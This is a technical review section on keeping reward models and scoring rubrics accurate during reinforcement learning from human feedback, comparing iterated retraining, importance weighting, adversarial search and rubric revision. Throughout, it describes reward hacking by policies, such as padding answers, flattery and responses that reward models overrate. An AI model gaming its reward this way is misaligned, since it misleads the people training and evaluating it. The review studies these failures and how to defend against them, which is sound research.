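The established method is to pause training, have people compare responses from the current policy, train a new reward model on their choices and then resume training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, credit Bai and colleagues at Anthropic with first repeating the full cycle of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in 2022. Reward models had proved unreliable for high-scoring responses, and the Anthropic team attributed this to a shortage of such responses in the training data. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025),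 in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, cite Meta's Llama 2 (2023) as another case of collecting new human comparisons on recent responses. They object that the method takes too much human labour to scale.

Company researchers have since looked for ways to update reward models without new human labels. Examples include *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba. Both papers report experiments, so they don't show what either company does routinely.

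### Why more of the old labels can't fix the error

Ackermann and colleagues, as explained earlier, argue that a reward model can't reproduce people's preferences exactly, so the parameters that fit best depend on the mix of responses. Let θ₀ be the best fit for the starting model's responses and θₜ the best fit for the current policy's. Unlimited labels on the old responses lead training only to θ₀, and

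Lₜ(θ₀) ≥ Lₜ(θₜ)

where Lₜ is the average loss on the current policy's responses.

The distribution of responses the reward model was trained on typically matches the policy's only at the first update. After that, the policy learns from rewards that are inaccurate for its own responses, so it may never become optimal, even with unlimited training.

The two fits can slope in opposite directions. Suppose the quality of an answer depends only on its length, and is 0.4 at 100 words, 0.6 at 200 and 300 words, and 0.4 at 400 words. The reward model can learn only a straight line. The starting model writes 45% of its answers at each of the two shorter lengths and 5% at each of the two longer ones, so the least-squares line rises by 0.066 per 100 words. Training on that reward makes answers longer. Once the percentages have reversed, the least-squares line falls by 0.066 per 100 words, but the old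 reward model still gives longer answers higher rewards.

The argument would fail if a reward model could represent people's preferences exactly and had unlimited labels on every kind of response, because the same parameters would be best for every mix. Larger reward models should therefore suffer less, which fits the slower decline that Gao and colleagues saw with larger proxies. Old labels can still help, because they reduce the part of the error that comes from having too few labels.

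### Reweighting old labels

The direct remedy is to label the new policy's responses. Ackermann and colleagues propose a cheaper one, importance weighting, which reuses the old labels and gives more influence to those that resemble what the policy now writes. When the reward model is retrained, the loss on each pair of responses y₁ and y₂ is multiplied by

w = [π(y₁) × π(y₂)] / [π₀(y₁) × π₀(y₂)]

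where π is the current policy and π₀ the starting model. On average, the weighted loss on the old pairs equals the ordinary loss on pairs from the current policy, so with enough data the fit approaches θₜ. In the length example, each long answer is now nine times as common as before and gets a weight of 9, while each short one gets 1/9. The weighted line falls by 0.066 per 100 words, as it should.

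Weighting the old pairs makes the estimate much noisier. Weights multiply within a pair, so a pair with two long answers gets a weight of 81, a mixed pair gets 1 and a pair with two short answers gets 1/81. Only 1% of the old pairs contain two long answers, but they carry 81% of the total weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 1,000 labelled pairs then give an estimate about as precise as 15 unweighted ones. Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that grows in proportion to the largest weight, so keeping the same guarantee with weights ten times as large takes about a hundred times as many labels.

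Real responses produce far larger weights than this. If the new policy makes each token in a 106-token response 5% more likely, the whole response becomes 176 times as likely, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of about 31,000. To control the noise, the researchers raised the weights to the power of 0.001 in their language-model experiments, which turns a weight of 31,000 into 1.01. This keeps the fit stable but removes nearly all of the correction the theory calls for.

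Importance weighting also requires the starting model's probability for every labelled response. Developers can compute this if their own model wrote the responses, but usually not for comparisons they bought or downloaded. Weighting also can't add information that the labels lack. A language model gives every possible response some probability, as the theory requires, but a trick the policy learns late in a run may not appear even once in the stored pairs.

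### Where the gains came from

To test the method, Ackermann and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to label 278,496 pairs of responses. They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 responses from the policy. The baseline for most tests was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO. PPO trains a second network, the value network, to predict rewards. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference answer. "Retrained" runs had three stages, each with its own reward model.

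| Task and policy | Fixed reward model | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B (GRPO) | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs with different random seeds, and the other rows are single runs. In another test, GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Retraining the reward model twice lengthened a run from 549 to 653 minutes.

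But the method changes two other things at each stage. It resets the value network, and it moves the reference model for the KL penalty, so that the penalty now measures distance from the policy at the start of the stage. The reasoning is that a reweighted reward model should be most accurate near that policy. One run of each variant on the summary task suggests how much each change contributed:

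| Variant | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 59.6% |
| Reset of the value network only | 60.0% |
| New KL reference only | 67.5% |
| Full method | 71.7% |

Moving the reference, without changing the reward model, accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. The remaining 4.2 points come from single runs, and results in the three-seed test varied by two or three points between seeds. The ablations also don't include retraining the reward model with equal weights. Without that comparison, the remaining gain can't be attributed to the weights themselves, especially since flattening had made them nearly equal. The gains from training in stages look solid, but the evidence that importance weighting causes them is much weaker.

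### Four rounds with fresh labels

Wolf and colleagues studied the more expensive option, which is to collect new labels on the latest policy's responses in each round. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million (160 million in some tests). A gold model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labellers.

In each round, the current policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public set of chatbot prompts, and the gold model chose the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model from the same initial checkpoint, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's responses to 2,000 held-out instructions with both the new reward model and the gold model. They ran four rounds with eight seeds per configuration, except for one configuration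 with four seeds.

After a single round of training, overoptimisation was severe, with the gold score falling below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence for every way of combining the preference data, provided the policy restarted from the base model each round. The gap between the reward and the gold score narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every configuration.

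The researchers compared three design choices:

| Choice | Option | Result by round four |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | All rounds together | Highest gold scores, above all between 50 and 200 nats |
| | Latest round only | Clear gain over round one |
| | A fixed-size sample from all rounds | Slightly better than latest only |
| Reward function | Latest reward model | About as good as the combinations below |
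| | Average score of all reward models | No clear gain at 70 million parameters |
| | One model with averaged parameters | No clear gain except at medium divergence |
| Starting policy | Base model | Most robust |
| | Last round's policy | Failed to recover from overoptimisation |
| | Interpolation between the two | Improved steadily but stayed behind |

Besides adding variety, keeping all the data gives the reward model 4,000 comparisons by round four, against 1,000 for either alternative. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Much of the full dataset's lead may therefore come from its size. A control run with 4,000 labels collected at the outset on the base model's responses would have helped to settle this, but the study did not include one.

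The "latest only" option gives cleaner evidence that fresh labels help, because only the source of the labelled responses changed between rounds. Each round trained the reward model on 1,000 comparisons and restarted the policy from the same base model, yet the fourth round did much better than the first.

Keeping old data also makes sense when the policy restarts, because a restarted policy first writes responses like the base model's and only later writes responses like those of the previous round. Training the reward model on data from every round covers this whole range, while training it on only the latest responses covers just the end. How the researchers drew the fixed-size sample mattered little. Making sure that each prompt appeared exactly once gave only a slight advantage at medium divergence.

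Combining reward models helped more when the models were larger. At 160 million parameters, averaging their scores or taking the lowest one came close to the results of keeping all the data. Every past reward model must then score each response, so this approach reduces reward model training but adds computation to each step of policy training.

### Restarting the policy

The policy each round started from determined whether a bad round did lasting damage. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score in the third and fourth rounds never rose above zero, although the reward models kept receiving new labels. A better reward model can't easily undo what a policy has learned, because an update acts only on responses that the policy writes. If a policy gives a plain answer 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 samples contain no plain answer, and in those groups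 the better reward model has nothing good to reinforce.

Interpolation starts round k from a weighted average of two sets of parameters:

startₖ = (1 − η) × startₖ₋₁ + η × endₖ₋₁

With η = 1, each round starts from the previous round's final policy, and smaller values move the starting point back toward where the previous round began. On average, this method improved with each round, but seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover. Wolf and colleagues suggest that it might match restarting after more rounds, since it did better with the larger reward model.

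Restarting from the base model discards the policy's progress and carries only the reward model forward. Bai and colleagues still did this each round.

Ackermann and colleagues appear to find the opposite, since their policy kept improving as it continued from stage to stage. The settings explain much of the difference. They trained their first reward model on hundreds of thousands of pairs and used a KL penalty of 0.05 or more, compared with 1,000 pairs and a penalty of 0.0001 for Wolf and colleagues. (The two penalties are not on quite the same scale, because the reward models differ.) Developers can probably continue from a policy that ends a round in good condition, but it is better to discard one that has spent thousands of steps exploiting a weak reward model. If they can't tell which they have, restarting is safer.

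### Comparing whole distributions of rewards

Average scores can hide disagreement about the best responses, which matter most because training moves the policy toward them. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of rewards from the proxy and gold models using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of how much two samples differ.

They first rescale each model's rewards to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because multiplying rewards by a positive constant or shifting them all doesn't change which policy is best. They then measure how similar any two rewards a and b are with a function such as

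k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 2)

which is 1 for equal rewards and near 0 for distant ones. The discrepancy is

MMD² = (average similarity within the proxy's rewards) + (average similarity within the gold rewards) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

MMD² is zero if both sets of rewards have the same distribution, because its terms cancel. Suppose the gold model gives −1 to half the responses and +1 to the other half, while the proxy gives −0.5 to 80% of them and +2 to the remaining 20%. Both sets have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so comparing means and variances would not reveal the difference. The average kernel value is 0.57 within the gold set, 0.69 within the proxy set, and 0.54 between the two, which gives an MMD² of 0.17. Most of the difference comes from the proxy's many rewards at −0.5 and its lack of rewards near +1.

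In the experiment, the discrepancy first fell as the policy approached the kind of responses the reward model was trained on, then rose at high KL divergence. This happened in every round, and fastest in the first. A reward model that is accurate at the start of a round therefore becomes less accurate as the policy moves past its training data, even when that data is recent.

The measure can miss serious errors because it compares two sets of rewards without checking which response received which reward. If the proxy gave +1 to every response that the gold model scored −1, and the reverse, the discrepancy would be zero even though the proxy would be useless. Rescaling also removes any overrating that applies equally to all the responses. A low value is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a good reward model, and developers still need to check how the two models rank individual responses.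 Computing the measure also requires gold scores, which in a real run would have to come from human ratings.

### Whether the rounds settle down

Ideally, repeated retraining would reach a reward model that no longer changes when developers optimise a policy against it, label the new responses and retrain. Wolf and colleagues borrow a theorem from the study of predictions that change what they predict, such as a credit score that leads applicants to alter their behaviour. The theorem guarantees that retraining converges steadily to such a reward model if the training loss is well behaved and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses.

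The condition on the policy's responses generally fails in reinforcement learning. Under the penalised objective described in the first section, changing the reward difference between two responses by Δ multiplies their relative odds by exp(Δ/β), where β is the weight on the KL penalty. A change of 0.01 multiplies the odds by 1.1 when β = 0.1 and by 7.4 when β = 0.005. At the smaller value, each retraining could send the policy in a new direction. A stronger KL penalty should therefore make the rounds more likely to settle, but it would also slow progress.

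Repeated retraining can converge even when the reward is wrong. If labellers consistently prefer flattery, each new batch of labels will match the reward model's high scores for it, and training can produce a flattering policy with no detectable gap between the scores and the labels.

### Labels from the policy's own progress

Updating the reward model without new human labels requires another source of information and risks letting the reward model and policy drift together. The two would then agree more and more closely while both moved away from what people want.

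This risk is most explicit in Mutual-Taught, a method by Shi and colleagues that alternates two steps. In the policy step, the current reward model ranks several responses to each prompt, and the policy learns from the resulting pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. In the reward step, the updated policy and its predecessor answer the same prompts, and the method labels the updated policy's response as better. The reward model then trains on these pairs, mixed with pairs from the policy step.

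The researchers started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a reward model of the same size. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares the policy's answers with its own, Mutual-Taught raised the policy's length-corrected win rate from 23.1% to 54.1%. Three rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model reached 47.2%, despite using more prompts to train the policy. On Arena-Hard, Mutual-Taught reached 38.4% and DPO reached 34.7%, but the Mutual-Taught answers were 19% longer and the reported win rate isn't corrected for length.

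The benefit of updating the reward model extended to a policy it had not trained with. A Mistral model scored 46.8% on AlpacaEval when trained with the updated reward model, compared with 42.0% when trained with the original.

On RewardBench, which tests reward models on labelled pairs, average accuracy rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. The entire gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose by 9.3 points. Accuracy on safety was unchanged, and small changes in the two chat categories cancelled out. Shi and colleagues attribute this pattern to the policy's stronger initial ability in reasoning, which made labels that favour newer responses more accurate there. If so, those labels are least accurate where the policy isn't really improving.

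In the earlier padding example, the old policy pads 10% of its responses, the new one pads 60%, and padded responses are worse. Suppose the program pairs one response from each policy and always labels the new policy's response as better. The new response is padded and the old one plain in 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of pairs, and the reverse is true in 0.4 × 0.1 = 4%. Only pairs that differ in this way can teach the reward model about padding, and 93% of them would have the wrong label.

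Mutual-Taught's filter against bad labels makes matters worse in this example. It discards a pair if the current reward model scores the older response higher by more than one standard deviation of its scores, here 0.09. The reward model gives padded responses 0.9 and plain ones 0.6, so the filter removes exactly the 4% of pairs that correctly favour a plain response. The method also saves several versions of the policy and keeps the one that beats its predecessor most often according to the same reward model, which would favour the version that pads most.

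Some constraints come from outside this loop. Each reward-model update restarts from the original reward model, which was trained on earlier preference data. The researchers also stop if no version of the policy wins at least 60% of comparisons with its predecessor. When they ran a second full pass, they restarted both models from their base versions. They warn that overoptimisation may occur if the iterations continue indefinitely.

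Ackermann and colleagues tested another way of generating labels, published by Lang, Huang and Li in 2024. It samples several responses to a prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and labels a response from the largest group as better than one from another group. In three of four tests, the policy ended up worse than with a fixed reward model. Ackermann and colleagues found no public code and wrote their own version, so the original might do better. But the method relies on a policy's most common answer being its best, and an overoptimised policy's most common answer may well be one that exploits the reward model.

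### Refitting to stored human critiques

Wang and colleagues keep using human judgement during training without collecting more of it. The policy they train is a judge that reads two responses, writes a critique and picks the better one. A verifier can check the pick against a human label, but a judge can be right half the time by guessing. Even when Gemini 2.5 Pro picked correctly, its critique failed to match the human reviewer's in 26% of cases.

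Some of the training pairs have human-written critiques as well as labels. The judge gets a reward of 0 for a wrong pick and 1 for a correct one, plus a bonus if its critique makes largely the same main points as the human one. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, extracts the points and calculates an F1 score, which combines the share of human points that the judge found with the share of the judge's points that were in the human critique. The bonus requires a score above 0.5.

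An earlier attempt scored the judge only on the share of human points it found. This led to reward hacking, presumably because a judge could list every conceivable flaw. If the human critique has two main points and the judge lists ten points, including those two, it has found 100% of the human points, but only 20% of its own are relevant. Its F1 score is therefore 0.33, and it gets no bonus.

Most preference data have no human critiques. To extend the bonus to those data, Wang and colleagues train another network, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the two responses and the judge's critique. This network faces the same problem as any reward model, since the judge's critiques change during training. In the offline version, MetaRM learns once from the initial judge's critiques and stays fixed. In the online version, every training step goes through the following sequence:

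1. The judge writes new critiques, both for pairs that have a human critique and for pairs that don't.
2. The program scores the first set against the stored human critiques.
3. MetaRM trains on those scores.
4. The updated MetaRM scores the remaining critiques, and the judge learns from all the rewards.

The fixed scorer started out about as accurate as the updated one but became less accurate as training went on, while the updated one stayed accurate. Judges trained with the updated scorer also did better, and matched judges that had human critiques for all their data, at least on data similar to the training set. Because both scorers were tested in the same kind of run, this is clearer evidence for updating than a comparison that also changes the KL reference or the amount of data. Updating slowed training moderately, making each step take 26% longer for a 7-billion-parameter judge and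 17% longer for a 32-billion-parameter one.

Across seven benchmarks, the smaller judge averaged 63.4%, compared with 61.6% when it learned from picks alone. (The paper gives 64.8% for the full method, but its seven listed scores average 63.4%.) The difference was larger when the judges were used to train another model. Four outside judges preferred the resulting responses 52% of the time on average, compared with 39% for those from a model trained with the picks-only judge, and the preferred responses were shorter.

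MetaRM does not drift along with the judge because the program compares each new critique with a fixed human critique, even if the judge changes its wording at every step. This protects the system only to the extent that the comparison is reliable. Of 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-5 mini judged 42 correctly with the human critique and only 24 without it. The sample is small, but it suggests that GPT-5 mini's accuracy depends mostly on the human text.

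The researchers measured MetaRM's accuracy on pairs from the same dataset as the human critiques, so its accuracy on the other training data is less certain. The approach also suits judges better than ordinary assistants, because a judge compares fixed pairs of responses and a critique written once stays relevant for the whole run. An assistant keeps writing new responses, and comments on old ones may not apply to them.

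### Searching for errors before the policy finds them

The methods above update the reward model after the policy has moved. Bukharin and colleagues try to anticipate where it would go. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a separate adversarial policy whose only job is to find responses that the reward model overrates. It can't measure true quality, so it uses a second reward model as a stand-in and maximises

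R₁(x, y) − λ R₂(x, y)

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ the score from the other one, and λ is usually greater than 1. The response also has to score higher on R₁ than the starting model's average response to that prompt. The search thus looks for responses that one reward model likes and the other strongly dislikes.

The program keeps the successful attacks, pairs each with an above-average response from the starting model, and labels that response as the better one. It adds about 1,000 such pairs to the original human comparisons and trains a new reward model from scratch. It then attacks the new model in the same way. After two rounds, the attacks no longer succeeded.

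In a test with a gold model, nearly every attack on the original reward model produced a response that the reward model overrated. An ordinary policy trained for three times as long as was useful produced such responses on only 8% of prompts. The attacks also succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. Some responses that these models scored highly had no punctuation or had random text in the middle. Bukharin and colleagues report that policies could train for three times as many steps against the strengthened reward models before reward hacking appeared.

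In the same experiment, disagreement between reward models barely correlated with gold scores among the starting model's ordinary responses (−0.05). The correlation was −0.70 among the adversarial responses, where disagreement was much larger. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that large disagreement is useful for finding failures, but that penalizing disagreement throughout training would mostly add noise.

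Adv-RM still learns mostly from human judgement because the original comparisons remain in the training set and the new pairs are a small addition. However, the labels on the new pairs are assumptions. If R₁ is right about an unusual but excellent response and R₂ is wrong, Adv-RM labels the response as bad, and the new reward model learns to penalise it. Enough of these mistakes would push the policy back toward the starting model's style.

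Like an ensemble, the search misses errors that its reward models share. If both models give a padded response 0.9, then with λ = 2 the adversary's reward for it is 0.9 − 1.8 = −0.9, so training steers the adversary away from such responses. When the attacks stop succeeding, developers know only that this search no longer finds disagreements between the models. A policy in ordinary training is rewarded by one model alone, so it can still learn to pad its responses.

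## Revising the scoring criteria during training

When the scorer is a judge with a rubric, developers can change the reward by editing text, without retraining a network. Several recent methods automate this by having a language model write new criteria while the policy trains. They are based on the premise that a fixed rubric distinguishes between fewer responses as the policy improves.

### Criteria that every response meets

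A criterion is saturated when all of a policy's answers to a question meet it. For example, if all eight answers to a medical question use plain language, a criterion for plain language gives them all the same score and so has no effect on GRPO's update.

As more criteria saturate, the remaining ones gain influence. If seven answers get full marks and the eighth misses one criterion, GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38, whether that criterion is worth five points or half a point. If all eight get full marks, the policy learns nothing from the group.

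In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), Chen, Jiang and colleagues measured how often all the responses to a prompt got the same score. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model that alternated on a fixed schedule between answering prompts and learning to write rubrics. On 100 fixed prompts, the scores were identical 27–32% of the time up to step 800, and 44% of the time at step 1,000. In a later run with a different schedule, 95.5% of the groups with identical scores scored 0.8 or above on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual cause was therefore a rubric that had become too easy, or a judge that applied it too leniently.

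Saturation is only one of the ways a rubric can fail:

| Fault | Scores on the criterion | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated criterion | Full marks for every response | Replace it or add a finer one |
| Wrong criterion | Differ, but favour worse responses | Correct or delete it |
| Missing criterion | None, because nothing measures the quality | Add it |

Only saturation can be detected from the scores alone. In the padding example, a criterion that rewards thorough-looking answers would clearly separate padded responses from plain ones, but would wrongly score the padded ones higher.

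A criterion can also look saturated by chance. If each response has a 90% chance of meeting it, all eight in a group will meet it 43% of the time. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, tested the effect of group size by using only some of the eight scores in each group. With four scores, a criterion looked saturated 13.2% of the time even though a hidden score was lower. With six, this error rate was 4.7%.

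### How DR Tulu adds and removes criteria

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer research questions by searching the web and scientific papers, then writing a long answer with citations. Each training question has its own rubric, which changes during the run:

1. Before training, a program searches the web for the question. A language model reads the results and writes initial criteria, which stay in use throughout.
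2. At each training step, the policy runs its own searches and writes several answers.
3. GPT-4.1 compares these answers, together with the search results behind them and the existing criteria, and writes up to five new criteria. Positive criteria describe strengths or newly found facts that the rubric doesn't yet cover. Negative ones describe faults, such as copying retrieved text word for word so that the citations look accurate.
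4. GPT-4.1-mini scores every answer on the initial, stored and new criteria, and the policy learns from the weighted total.
5. The program calculates the standard deviation of the scores on each criterion. It deletes any added criterion whose standard deviation is zero, and keeps a limited number of those with the largest values.

When the buffer is full, the last step favours criteria that split the answers evenly, even if a rare fault matters more. With eight answers and yes-or-no scores, a criterion that four answers meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.33 for a criterion that a single answer fails. The program also deletes a criterion against a fault once no answer in the group has that fault, so GPT-4.1 has to detect the fault again if it comes back.

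In a small experiment, Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request, to write a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering. The only initial criterion was that the answer should mention the first paper to propose the technique. Some answers unexpectedly contained Python code. In the run with evolving criteria, new negative criteria penalised irrelevant code, and answers containing it became less common than in a run that kept only the initial criterion. But almost any addition would improve a rubric with one criterion, so the result is weak evidence of how large the benefit would be in normal use.

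In a larger comparison, the average score on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower when the researchers trained with only the initial criteria, and the difference grew during training. The whole reinforcement-learning stage raised the final model's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, so most of that gain probably didn't depend on revising the criteria.

### When to revise

Writing new criteria at every step takes many extra model calls, which are unnecessary while the existing rubric still works. Chen and colleagues designed RACE, a method that revises the rubric only when the scores show signs of a problem. One model serves as both policy and rubric writer but trains in one role at a time, while a frozen judge with 1.7 billion parameters does the scoring.

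In the policy phase, the program sorts the groups of responses:

- If the scores differ enough, the policy learns from the group.
- If both the scores and the responses are nearly identical, the program ignores the group, because a better rubric would have little to distinguish.
- If the scores are nearly identical but the responses vary, the program treats this as a rubric failure. It leaves the group out of the policy's update and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for rubric training.

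This sorting can be wrong. For example, it would count eight correct but differently written solutions to a math problem as a rubric failure, even if they all deserve the same score.

The program counts a group as saturated if its average score is high and its standard deviation is at most 0.06. When a moving average of the saturated share reaches 40%, training switches from the policy to the rubric writer. It switches back when the writer's average reward over the last five steps is no more than 0.005 above its average over the five steps before. The program adjusts these switching thresholds from their starting values to bring policy phases close to 25 steps and rubric phases close to 12, so the timing still partly follows a schedule.

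During the rubric phase, the model writes new rubrics for a stored prompt and the judge uses each one to score the same two responses again. The reward for a new rubric is

(new difference in scores) / (old difference, or 0.05 if that is larger)

with limits of −1 and 1. The difference is always the old favourite's score minus the other's. If the old scores were 0.84 and 0.74, a rubric that gives 0.80 and 0.74 earns 0.6, and one that reverses the order gets a negative reward. The old rubric's ranking thus serves as the answer key. If it put a padded answer above a plain one, training penalises any new rubric that corrects the mistake. RACE can restore a lost distinction, but it has no way to tell that a distinction was wrong.

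The trained policy averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM, a method that switches roles every 50 steps. The benchmarks cover mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge and have checkable answers, so a policy couldn't raise its score by pleasing a judge. When Chen and colleagues still sorted the groups but used random phase lengths, the average fell to 71.4, which supports switching when there is evidence of saturation. However, changing the target lengths from 25 and 12 steps to 10 and 5 also reduced the average to 71.4, so well-chosen targets seem to matter as much as the trigger. The baseline figures come from earlier publications, which makes small differences harder to interpret.

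RACE didn't eliminate saturation. All responses got the same score in 24.5% of groups over the run, although this share didn't rise as training went on.

### One checkpoint, two rubrics

By the end of a run, a policy trained with revised criteria may differ in many ways from the policy it is compared with. To isolate the effect of a single revision, Tian and colleagues ran two branches from the same checkpoint. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write film scripts from short creative requests, with separate training for 2D animation, 3D or stop-motion animation, and live action. All requests for one type of video shared a rubric with six criteria.

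GPT-5.4 revised the shared rubric by reading 12 to 16 recent scripts with their scores, tightening criteria that were too easy and rewriting those that were too hard. At the first revision for each video type, one branch kept the old rubric and the other adopted the new one. Both trained for 20 more steps with the same optimiser state, random state and data order.

GPT-5.4 scored scripts for all 596 test requests every five steps. It used twelve fixed measures, such as whether events follow logically and whether a crew could film the scenes, and converted the total to a scale from 0 to 100. The branch using the revised rubric led by an average of 0.12 points at step 5 and 0.79 at step 20, and it finished ahead for all three types.

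Only the rubric differed, so this is good evidence that it caused the difference in scores. The effect is small, though, because each script can earn up to 24 raw points and a lead of 0.79 is about a fifth of a raw point per script. The comparison also used only one pair of branches for each video type, and the model that scored the scripts had also written the revisions.

Full training runs, averaged over four random seeds, allow a wider comparison:

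| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.66 |
| Shared rubric, fixed | 72.81 |
| Shared rubric, revised | 73.89 |
| Rubric for each request, fixed | 71.98 |
| Rubric for each request, new criteria reward desired qualities | 73.96 |
| Rubric for each request, new criteria target flaws | 75.80 |
| DR Tulu's method, adapted to scripts | 70.37 |

In the versions with a rubric for each request, GPT-5.4 may replace a criterion only if all eight scripts got full marks on it, and may replace at most three at once. Before the policy learns from these scripts, the judge scores them on the replacement criteria. In one case, all eight scripts included every ghost story element the request asked for, so the new criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier events. A script whose reveal accounted for the clues kept full marks, while one that called the ghost a fear of failure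 without explaining the supernatural events got zero.

Criteria that target flaws created new differences between scores in 78.2% of updates, compared with 67.5% for criteria that describe desired qualities. This may be why the criteria that target flaws worked better. The extra scoring and writing increased the number of model calls by 7.8%.

DR Tulu's method did worse here than a fixed rubric, which conflicts with the gain Shao and colleagues found. Tian and colleagues argue that choosing criteria by their spread can discard useful ones. The adaptation also generated its criteria without web searches, one of the original method's main sources of new information. The result is weak evidence against DR Tulu's method because it comes from a rival team's version.

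Once a saturated criterion is replaced, the policy may stop meeting it. The researchers checked 940 updates by sampling eight new scripts for each request. All eight still got full marks on the old criteria in only 56% of cases at the end of the first pass through the data, and in 66% by the end of training. Most failures were isolated, since about 90% of individual scripts met all the old criteria by the end. Some would have occurred without any replacement, because the updates were chosen at moments when all eight scripts happened to succeed. A developer could guard against relapse by occasionally scoring new responses on retired criteria.

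### Models that learn to write the criteria

RACE trains its own rubric writer, whereas DR Tulu and RARE rely on an outside model. Two other methods with nearly identical names also train the writer, but they keep it under control in different ways. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds two adapters (small sets of trainable parameters) to a shared base model, one for writing answers and one for writing rubrics. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single policy for both tasks, with a different prompt for each.

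| | EvoRubrics | EvoRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | A separate adapter | The policy itself |
| What checks them | Comparison with a prepared rubric | A frozen copy of the starting policy, plus agreement among new rubrics |
| Who scores the answers | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
| What stays fixed | Prepared rubric, base model and judge | Base criteria, checker and judge |
| Who scores the final test | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

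In EvoRubrics, the rubric writer earns rewards for rubrics that separate the current answers, cover varied topics and stay close in meaning to the prepared rubric. It also earns a reward if the policy can use the new rubric to revise its answers so that the judge scores them higher on the prepared rubric. The policy's own reward is its average score on the new rubrics alone, so the prepared rubric influences that reward only by guiding the writer.

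A self-supervised variant removes the prepared rubric and measures the improvement on the new rubric instead. This leaves little to keep the criteria relevant. Suppose a new criterion asks for a list with exactly three items, and half the answers already contain such a list. The criterion separates the answers as well as any yes-or-no criterion can, and the policy can easily revise the other half to meet it. The criterion would therefore earn a high reward whether or not such lists make the answers better. Ding and colleagues report that the variant still improved the policy, but the judge used in training also graded the tests.

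EvoRubric keeps its fixed criteria in the policy's reward. For each question, the policy writes eight answers and four sets of new criteria. The frozen copy rejects criteria that are redundant, contain errors or require something the question doesn't support. For writing criteria, the policy earns rewards when they are valid, when they separate the answers, and when the sets agree. Agreement is the correlation between one set's scores and the average scores from the others. If one set gives four answers 1, 1, 0 and 0 and the others average 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the correlation is 0.95. Since the same policy wrote all the sets, they may also agree on a mistake, as ensembles of reward models do.

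The method also stores up to ten evolved criteria for each question. It adds criteria only from the set with the highest agreement. It removes a stored criterion when every answer shows the desired behaviour, and drops the oldest ones if the memory is full. When the question comes up again, the policy's reward is its score on the fixed criteria, plus an average of its scores on the stored and new criteria, minus a penalty for excessive length.

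Guan and colleagues tested the method on medicine, writing and science with three seeds per model:

| Average over five benchmarks | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubrics | 52.90 | 59.05 |
| New criteria from an untrained writer | 53.19 | 59.07 |
| EvoRubric | 56.28 | 61.13 |

New criteria from an untrained writer of the same size hardly helped. The gain appeared when the writer was also trained and the program checked its work. Removing the writer's training reward, while keeping the checks and the memory, lowered scores on the two medical benchmarks by 3.55 and 3.82 points. So the benefit of revision seems to depend heavily on which model writes the criteria and how.

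### Whether revision keeps the reward faithful

New criteria can make scores differ again without making them match quality any better. Revisions also make progress harder to follow, because rewards from before and after a revision are not comparable. When Tian and colleagues replaced saturated criteria with ones that target flaws, the same scripts went from full marks on the old criteria to an average of 0.82 on the new ones. If one of six equally weighted criteria is replaced with a similar drop, the mean reward falls by 0.03 even though the scripts are the same. An operator could mistake this for a decline in the policy, as with an unannounced change of judge.

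Scoring the same responses with the old and new rubrics directly measures how much a revision shifts the reward. Tian and colleagues do this for every revision and reject a new shared rubric if it moves the average reward by more than 0.35. Rewards range from 0 to 1, so this limit still allows large shifts, and a reward chart needs a break at each revision. Progress across revisions has to be tracked with measures that don't change. Within a training step, the shift does no harm as long as the same version of the rubric scores the whole group of responses.

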